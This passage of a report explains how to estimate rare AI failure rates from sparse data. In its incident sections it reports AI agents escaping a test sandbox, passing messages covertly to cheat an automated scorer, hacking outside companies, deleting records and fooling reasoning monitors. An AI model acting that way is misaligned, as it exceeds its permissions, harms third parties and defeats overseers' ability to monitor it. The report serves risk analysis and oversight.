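# Calibrating models of rare AI failures when few events have been observed

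## What is estimated, and why few events make it hard

A model of rare AI failures estimates how likely an AI system is to cause severe harm over some period, and how large that harm would be. The people who build such models have few recorded cases of that harm to work from, or none. Most of the methods now available for AI come from other fields that faced this problem long before. Hydrologists size dams for floods larger than any they have measured, insurers price earthquake coverage in cities where nobody alive has felt a strong earthquake, and nuclear engineers estimate accident frequencies for reactors that have never had an accident.

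Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Regulators who read these assessments then have to decide how much to trust them.

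Insurers need the same two quantities to set a premium, and mostly lack them. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS lists AI losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars (an Air Canada chatbot) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic's copyright settlement), and groups them all under one failure mode, a system that confidently generates false content. That description fits poorly, because the list also includes a $25 million deepfake fraud on the engineering firm Arup, and neither that fraud nor a copyright settlement is a case of a chatbot getting a fact wrong. Nobody can usefully average these sums without first deciding which of them count as the same kind of event.

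### The terms

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, following the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. It also presents an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), which has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does.

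Suppose a firm rents out an AI agent that maintains its customers' databases. An *event* is one occurrence of the failure under study, which the analysts define in writing before they count. In this example, an event occurs when the agent destroys data that no backup can restore. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for an event, such as a million agent-hours of work a year. The *rate* is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. At a rate of one event per million agent-hours, this firm would expect one event a year. *Severity* is the size of the harm from an event, such as $1 million in lost business.

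The choice of exposure unit can change how high a failure rate seems. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years. They divide a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes the aircraft is always flying. For an aircraft that flies a third of the time, the same limit is one catastrophe in about 342,000 aircraft-years.

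*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the firm's analysts give a 5% probability to each of 200 predictions, about ten should come true. The word also means setting a model's parameters to produce that agreement. *Validation* is testing a model against evidence that was not used to set its parameters, as when analysts fit a model to the events of 2025 and compare it with those of 2026. Models of catastrophes are hard to validate because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, the outcomes needed for the test have not occurred.

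Two more terms come from insurance and hydrology. An *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of loss, the probability that a year's loss is larger. For example, the database firm's curve might show a 1% chance of losing more than $12 million in a year. A *return level* is the size that events exceed on average once in a stated period, so a 100-year return level of $10 million means that one event per century, on average, costs more than that. Two such events can still happen in the same year. According to *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, US insurers watch the losses that have a 1% and a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in a year, known as the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 year losses. The exceedance curve has two versions, one for the largest single event in a year and one for the year's total. The two are nearly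 the same when events are very rare, but the curve for the total is higher when several events can happen in a year.

### Equal averages, unequal tails

The expected loss for a year is the rate times the exposure times the mean severity:

E[S] = λ × t × E[X]

Here S is the year's total loss, λ the rate, t the exposure and X the severity of one event. The formula holds if the severity of events does not depend on their number. For the database firm, it gives one event a year times $1 million, or $1 million a year.

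Many different loss distributions have that average. Suppose two analysts agree on one event a year and a mean severity of $1 million, and disagree only about the shape of the severity distribution. With x in millions of dollars, the first believes that the probability of an event costing more than x is e^(−x), which falls quickly as x grows. The second believes that it is (1 + 2x)^(−1.5), which falls slowly. Both distributions have a mean of $1 million.

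| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Median cost of an event | $0.69 million | $0.29 million |
| 100-year return level | $4.6 million | $10.3 million |
| 1,000-year return level | $6.9 million | $49.5 million |

A typical event in the heavy-tailed world costs less than half as much as one in the thin-tailed world, so the heavy-tailed world usually looks milder. But about a third of its expected loss comes from the 1% of events that cost more than $10 million. In the thin-tailed world, events that large contribute 0.05% of the expected loss. A record of twenty events from the heavy-tailed world has about an 80% chance of containing none that large, so averaging the twenty costs would probably underestimate the expected loss.

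This problem arises in practice when modeling AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, applies their method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes make up much of the expected harm. Yet its main result is a range for expected annual harm, which is an average, and the table shows how much an average can leave out.

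A single point on the exceedance curve has a similar weakness. An insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing more than the 1-in-100 year loss, but that figure doesn't show how much more it could lose. Some insurers therefore use the average of all losses beyond that point. Clark and colleagues recommend this average but caution that it depends on the part of the curve that analysts know least about.

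### Failures per run and losses to society

"Failure rate" can mean how often a model misbehaves per query or per rollout (one sampled run of the model on a task). It can also mean how often society suffers a severe loss because of AI. People arguing about AI risk easily confuse the two, though the evidence for each rate is quite different.

Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it misbehaves per run by running it many times. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating such probabilities, calculates that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes on the order of ten million runs, though in principle more money buys more runs. Such small probabilities matter because of the scale of deployment. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent in deployment. A failure with a probability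 of one in ten million per query will probably not appear in a million test runs, but it will occur about a hundred times a day in a service that answers a billion queries daily.

Severe losses to society can be observed only as they occur, because history cannot be rerun to collect more of them. They also depend on a chain of circumstances beyond what a laboratory can sample. Murray and colleagues model an AI-enabled cyberattack with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage if every step succeeds. The AI model's behaviour per query is only one influence on these factors.

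A safeguard's failure rate can be only loosely related to an attacker's chance of success. If a safeguard lets through one harmful request in a thousand, an attacker who asks 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of getting at least one answer. Halving the failure rate lowers that chance only to 63%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker learns from the first hundred failures how to make the next attempt, so a calculation that assumes independence underestimates the chance of success.

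Capability tests measure societal risk even less directly. Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds do not measure risk. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. A high score on a hacking benchmark is a reason to raise an estimate of harm, but the size of the increase depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves.

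Losses to society can also occur together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence of losses among the conditions for insurability. It singles out reliance on a few foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build products, as a threat to that independence, because one upstream failure can affect the customers of many insurers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, describes one provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Ten thousand claims from one defect give plenty of information about the severity of that event, but they count as only one event when estimating how often such defects occur.

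### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the database firm's rate really is one event a year and events occur independently. There is still a 37% chance of a year with none and an 8% chance of a year with three or more. Engineers call this chance variation *aleatory* uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) states explicitly that no amount of study removes it. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the standard risk study of a reactor.) The firm can, however, work with the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its mean, and hold enough money for a bad year.

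In practice, the firm's rate of one a year is an estimate from a short record, and a true rate of half or double that could easily have produced the same record. This *parameter uncertainty* will shrink with more data. Until then, the firm can repeat the calculation over a range of rates so that the result reflects the uncertainty.

The model may also have the wrong form. For example, the agents may share a bug and fail in batches, or the developer may ship a new version in March, after which the old rate no longer applies. More data of the same kind does not fix this. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, where extra observations locate the line more precisely but cannot make it curve. Similarly, if an analyst has committed to the thin-tailed severity curve in the table, each new event sharpens the estimate of the mean but leaves the tail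 wrong. The remedy is to build several models on different assumptions and see how much their results differ. Clark and colleagues say that estimating this uncertainty for natural disasters requires several models, and that commercial catastrophe models (simulations of possible disasters and the losses they cause) typically come without confidence bands around their curves.

The NRC treats *completeness* as a further, separate case, in which nobody put the accident into the model. For items missing from a plant's study, its guidance is to use a conservative or bounding analysis, which estimates the worst effect the omission could have. This works only for omissions somebody has noticed. People use AI systems for almost anything, so a model of their failures presumably has more unnoticed omissions than a model of a reactor's.

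A narrow interval around an estimate often accounts only for parameter uncertainty. Readers who treat it as the total uncertainty will find the interval wrong more often than its stated level implies.

### Three kinds of evidence

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, sort the available evidence into experimental evidence, historical evidence and expert judgement. Experimental evidence, from benchmarks, simulations and other trials of models, can show that a capability exists, but not how likely or how damaging its use would be in the world. Historical evidence, mainly incident reports, is incomplete and lacks detail, because many failures go unreported and it is often unclear how much of the harm AI caused. Experts struggle to give informed probabilities without experimental and historical data to calibrate on.

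Underwriters face all of these gaps. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* quotes a June 2026 report by the broker Gallagher Re, which wrote that current methods of evaluating AI "were not designed for underwriting". The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and, according to CSIS, found that most of the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

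## Defining the failure and counting incidents and exposure

To estimate a failure rate from historical evidence, analysts have to define the event and set a severity threshold, choose a unit of exposure, list the events, decide which are independent, and estimate how many went unreported. These decisions can change the estimated rate by a factor of hundreds, as the hacking incidents of 2026 show.

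In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. None of these developers had meant its models to attack real companies.

### What counts as an event

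An analyst might define the event as an agent escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment where a developer runs a test. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition because, according to OpenAI, the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Anthropic's cases fit less well. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so Claude had no barrier to break through.

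The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model did not escape in this case either, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic's cases count if the failure is defined as unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and widening the definition to any unauthorised action online adds the institute's case.

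Definitions that depend on a model's motives are less reliable than those based on its actions, because it is easier to agree on whether an agent logged in with a stolen password than on why. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude mistook the real systems for part of a simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and it classed their behaviour as misaligned. An analyst counting cases of misalignment from the same logs would have recorded none in July and three after the assessment.

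Analysts also have to be able to check whether an incident meets the severity threshold. A dollar threshold would be hard to apply here because the developers' accounts include no dollar figure for the damage. A threshold based on the level of access works better. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In the worst case that Anthropic described in July, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. According to the later assessment, the model also deleted records, so an analyst who relied on the July account would have underestimated the severity. None of these incidents would meet the much higher threshold in California's SB 53.

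### About 710, nine or two

Suppose the event is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a developer's test. The total depends on whether analysts count the agent runs involved, the separate incidents, or the causes that incidents share.

| Developer | Agent runs | Incidents | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | about 700 | 1 | Artifactory and a message board |
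| Anthropic | 7 | 4 | Tests by Irregular |
| Meta | at least 1 | 1 | Tests by Irregular |
| Google | at least 1 | 3 | Tests by Irregular |
| Total | about 710 | 9 | 2 |

The figure of 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

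These 700 agents did not make independent decisions. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board, and hundreds switched to the attack after others posted a technique for getting into the servers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Statisticians adjust for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

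n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents in the cluster and ρ is the correlation between the decisions of any two of them. With 1,200 agents, the effective sample is about 20 agents if the correlation is only 0.05, and two if it is 0.5. Analysts would need data from several message boards to estimate the correlation, but METR's data mostly cover one.

The other eight incidents took place in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic traced its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement that appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes. If each developer had its own faulty setup with Irregular,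 there were four causes instead of two. The incident count is probably too low as well. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described further incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Which count to use depends on the purpose. A researcher studying how models behave needs the runs, and an insurer of the hacked companies needs the incidents, since each could produce a claim. For estimating how often such trouble starts, the causes are the best choice, because the usual formulas for rates assume independent events. Analysts can then model the number of incidents per cause separately. If causes arrive independently at rate λ and each brings M incidents, the yearly total has this mean and variance:

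mean = λ × E[M], variance = λ × E[M²]

Suppose we expect two causes next year, and each is equally likely to produce one incident or eight. The expected total is nine incidents, with a standard deviation of about 8 and a 14% chance of a year with none. If we instead expected nine independent incidents, the standard deviation would be 3 and the chance of a year with none about 0.01%. An insurer that ignored the clustering would hold too little money for a bad year, and might take a year without incidents as proof that the problem was gone. Two causes are too few to show how large clusters usually are.

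### Choosing the unit of exposure

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into outside systems, or one in 23,500. In August the company found a seventh, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The apparent rate was now one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first, even though the number of events had risen.

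The larger denominator includes non-cyber tests, training environments and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a model starts), most of which gave Claude little opportunity to hack anyone. A useful measure of exposure counts only situations in which the event could happen. For Anthropic's incidents, those would be runs in which a model had a hacking task and a working internet connection. The 141,006 runs are closer to this measure because Anthropic selected runs where it believed Claude could have got online, but they leave out the transcripts with internet access that the first search missed.

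OpenAI's case has the same problem. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, only 3.5% did. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark, whose developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Runs on impossible tasks with access to a shared server would therefore be a better unit for predicting a repeat, but outsiders can rarely count such a specific unit.

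Runs also differ greatly in length. The seven Claude runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A count of runs gives a 34-hour attempt the same weight as one that ends after ten minutes, even though the longer run has far more chances to go wrong. Counting agent-hours corrects for this if the risk per hour is roughly constant, but does so poorly if agents become more reckless after many hours of failure.

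### What the incident databases record

Analysts mostly depend on public databases for failures outside the laboratories. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports, largely news stories, and group those about the same event under one incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify that database's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm that a count is right. The OECD's monitor finds events in the news, and each entry has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the monitor labels the event an incident or a hazard (an event that could have caused harm). None of the three measures how much people use the systems involved, so their counts alone don't give failure rates.

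The number of OECD entries doesn't match the number of break-ins. Two entries dated 6 August appear to describe the same Meta breach. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations share a single entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). An analyst who counted entries would therefore count Meta's breach twice and Anthropic's three break-ins as one.

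Growth rates from such databases are no more reliable. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found yearly growth between 29.7% and 62.2%, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies the count by 3.7 and the higher by 11. Eling warns against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates, because they also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover. An actuary would need to separate these effects from the underlying risk and to know the cost of each event.

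Eling also found that, in the OECD's data, physical harm is more than twice as common for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Because this comparison covers only reported incidents, it doesn't measure how often either kind of system causes harm in use. The difference might also arise because the unsupervised group contains more vehicles and other machines that can injure people.

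The type of record also affects which failures look common. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) finds that misinformation dominates the incidents, while US lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A false story can attract press coverage without giving anyone grounds to sue, whereas copyright holders have the motive and the money to sue. An insurer that priced liability cover from incident counts would probably put too much weight on misinformation. Incident counts also don't capture accumulation losses, in which claims pile up across several lines of insurance. RAND identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause such losses.

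### Estimating what went unreported

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so a database that relied on victims' reports would have missed both. Anthropic began its search only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A report of zero incidents from a developer that has never searched its logs is much less informative than a report of zero after a careful search.

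When two searches cover the same ground, analysts can estimate the number of missed events by capture–recapture, a method from wildlife biology. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ events and have m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its widest search found the same three plus one more. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent and that every incident was equally easy to find. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it designed the wide search, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged. In another test, Anthropic found that monitors reading the models' reasoning would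 have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning convinced them that the model's environment was simulated. If both searches tended to miss the same kind of incident, the formula would underestimate the total.

Reporting delays can also be mistaken for a trend. Anthropic's incidents go back to January and Google's to May, but the companies only began disclosing them in late July. A chart by disclosure date therefore shows a sudden rise in the summer, even though the incidents began months earlier. Insurers use the delays in past claims to estimate how much money to set aside for claims that are "incurred but not reported". AI analysts can at least date events by when they happened and treat the most recent months as incomplete.

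### Counting precursors

When severe events are too rare to count, lesser events on the same path can enlarge the record. The NRC has done this for reactors since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When an emergency generator fails, for example, the programme's analysts calculate the probability that this failure would have led to damage to the reactor core, given the safeguards that still worked. They count the event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimate of the accident rate even if no core was damaged:

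rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / t

The database firm from the previous section could do the same. If its agents delete live data 50 times a year and the backup fails in 2% of these cases, the firm should expect one unrecoverable loss a year. It can detect a change in the rate of deletions within months, but would need years to detect it from unrecoverable losses alone.

The method assumes that the fraction of precursors that lead to severe events stays constant. Suppose a new version of the agent halves the deletions to 25 but often deletes the backup as well, so that recovery now fails 20% of the time. The firm would then expect five unrecoverable losses a year instead of one, even though the drop in precursors made the agent look safer.

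Many precursor incidents occurred at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable paths, and it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

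The path changed within a day, when the agents found a new way to exchange messages by writing them into folder names. They soon exploited another unknown flaw to get online. OpenAI says that the agents that started the new board came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The earlier events may therefore have made the later one more likely, whereas generators in a reactor do not learn from each other's failures. Reactor studies also assume that analysts can specify the failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot do this for frontier AI.

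Hindsight also distorts lists of precursors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed. The company pieced the sequence together because it was investigating a severe event, and similar episodes that led nowhere probably attract much less scrutiny. Analysts who use only precursors from investigated severe events will overestimate the chance that a precursor leads to one. To avoid this, a developer has to define precursors in advance and log every one, including those that look harmless.

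### Trends from a changing denominator

Suppose the database firm's customers start giving its agents longer jobs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a run | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Deletions | 50 | 90 |
| Deletions per 100,000 runs | 50 | 90 |
| Deletions per million agent-hours | 50 | 30 |

Deletions per run rose by 80%, while deletions per hour fell by 40%. The rate per run matters to a customer deciding whether to hand over one of these longer jobs. The rate per hour is more useful to an engineer checking whether the agent has become more reliable, although longer jobs may also be harder.

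Incident counts in public databases can also rise because more people use AI. If reported incidents grow by 62.2% in a year, the highest annual rate that Eling found, and use of AI doubles, incidents per use fall by 19%. If use grows by only 20%, incidents per use rise by 35%. Both calculations assume that people report the same share of incidents every year, which is unlikely because news coverage of AI has grown.

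A failure rate pooled across old and new models can hide a trend. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A rate that pools these models depends mostly on how much work each one did. A newer model can also be worse. Suppose that in the database firm's second year, an old model worked two million hours and made 20 deletions, while a new one worked one million hours and made 70. The pooled rate of 30 per million hours is lower than the previous year's. But if the new model takes over all three million hours in the third year and its deletion rate stays the same, the firm should expect 210 deletions, rather than the 90 predicted from the pooled rate.

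## What zero, one or three events say about a rate

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. This works badly for small counts. With no events, for example, it gives a rate of zero, which isn't credible. It is more useful to find the range of rates that could plausibly have produced the record. For rare AI failures this range is usually wide, so the estimate depends heavily on what the analysts believed before they saw the data.

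### No failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. This gives the *rule of three*: if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

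In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of either the original or the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures, which bounds each model's failure rate at 1 in 670 but doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Confirming that it had took a few hundred thousand runs, though sampling methods that make failures more common need far fewer.

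Developers often report tests of about this size with no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 930. They also cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a failure share of 0.0%. Readers need the number of samples to turn such a percentage into a bound.

### One, two or three events

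When events occur independently at a constant rate, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number, the probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

An exact 95% interval leaves out the values of μ that fit the observed count badly. Its lower limit is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, and its upper limit is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

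| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14 |

The upper limit for zero events is 3.69 instead of 3 because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. If the database firm has one unrecoverable loss in a million agent-hours, its true rate could be as low as one loss in 40 million hours or as high as five or six losses per million hours. The hacking incidents of 2026 came from about two shared causes, so the interval for the expected number of causes in another period with the same exposure runs from 0.24 to 7.22. This interval doesn't account for unreported incidents.

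Small counts also make it hard to detect improvement. Suppose the firm has three losses one year and none the next, with the same number of agent-hours in both years. If the rate hadn't changed, each loss would have been equally likely to fall in either year, so all three would fall in the first year one time in eight. Even if the firm had introduced a new safeguard between the two years, luck would also be a reasonable explanation for the drop.

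### Adding prior knowledge with a gamma distribution

Analysts usually know something about a system before they count its failures. Bayesian estimation lets them include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown rate, which they update with the data to get a *posterior*. For Poisson counts, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k events in an exposure of t, the posterior is also a gamma distribution:

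prior: Gamma(a, b)

posterior: Gamma(a + k, b + t)

posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + t)

The prior acts like an earlier record of a events in b units of exposure. Suppose two analysts at the database firm choose different priors. The first uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that adds little information, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. The second knows that similar agents from other vendors caused two unrecoverable losses in 20 million hours, so sets a = 2 and b = 20. The table shows their estimates per million agent-hours, with 95% upper bounds in brackets.

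| Record | Jeffreys prior | Prior from other vendors |
|---|---|---|
| No events in 1 million hours | 0.50 (1.92) | 0.095 (0.23) |
| No events in 100 million hours | 0.005 (0.019) | 0.017 (0.040) |
| 30 events in 100 million hours | 0.31 (0.40) | 0.27 (0.35) |

After a million hours without a loss, the first analyst expects 0.5 losses in the next million hours and the second expects about 0.1. If the mean loss is $1 million, an insurer would need to charge $500,000 to cover the expected loss under the first estimate and $95,000 under the second. Both priors are defensible. The second uses more evidence, but it is better only if the other vendors' agents are similar to this one.

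More hours without an event don't settle the disagreement. With no events, the posterior mean is a / (b + t), so as t grows, the ratio of the two estimates approaches the ratio of the two values of a, which is four here. The second analyst becomes the more pessimistic one, because the prior from other vendors includes two losses. But thirty events would bring the estimates within about 15% of each other.

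### Taking the worst case over the priors

A gamma prior requires analysts to specify a whole curve, and few can justify its exact shape. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which analysts state only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

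Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Their assessor believes with probability θ that the car's fatality rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The assessor also accepts that the rate cannot be below some tiny floor, since even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting. The question is how confident the assessor can be, after n miles without a death, that the rate is below some less demanding bound, p. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a rate just above p, where clean miles are least able to expose it. The assessor's confidence is then at least:

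θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that, by the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, while an assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

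The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assessor's earlier confidence, which has to come from something other than road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even then, no number of event-free miles supports a bound tighter than the original goal.

The method requires many more miles if there has been a death. To support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the assessor who began 90% sure needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect, so the death almost certainly came from a car that doesn't meet it. This result depends on the floor, which the paper sets at one death in 10^15 miles. A floor of one in 10^12 would reduce the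 requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, so assessors have to justify the floor as carefully as their other beliefs.

Assessors can also be less cautious than they intend. The most pessimistic prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a bound, is generally not the most pessimistic for another, such as the expected rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using a prior for the wrong question gives results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the log counts a safety monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards.

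### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain what these calculations imply for systems that must almost never fail. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show from testing alone that an aircraft meets the US limit of one such failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft in constant flight would take 342 years to log those hours.

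A clean record also gives little assurance about periods much longer than itself. Under a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0, a system that has run for time t without failing has this probability of running for a further time s without failing:

t / (t + s)

After one clean year, the chance that the next year is also clean is 50%, and the chance that the next ten years are all clean is about 9%. These probabilities depend on the prior, but a short record cannot support a claim about a much longer period unless the prior is strong.

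Other evidence can in principle make up the difference, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that it would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. Engineers of conventional software can use proofs that parts of the design are correct, and the record of similar systems that went through the same checks. Zhao and colleagues argue that most established methods can't be used with machine learning, so assessors depend more on testing.

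The limit is even more severe for catastrophes that affect society. Suppose some type of AI catastrophe hasn't happened in four years of widespread use. The 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.75 a year, which rules out almost no estimate that anyone seriously holds. We would need 300 years without such a catastrophe to show, from the record alone, that it happens less than once a century. Adding users shortens the wait only if their risks are independent, which is doubtful when they share a model.

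### The record of driverless cars

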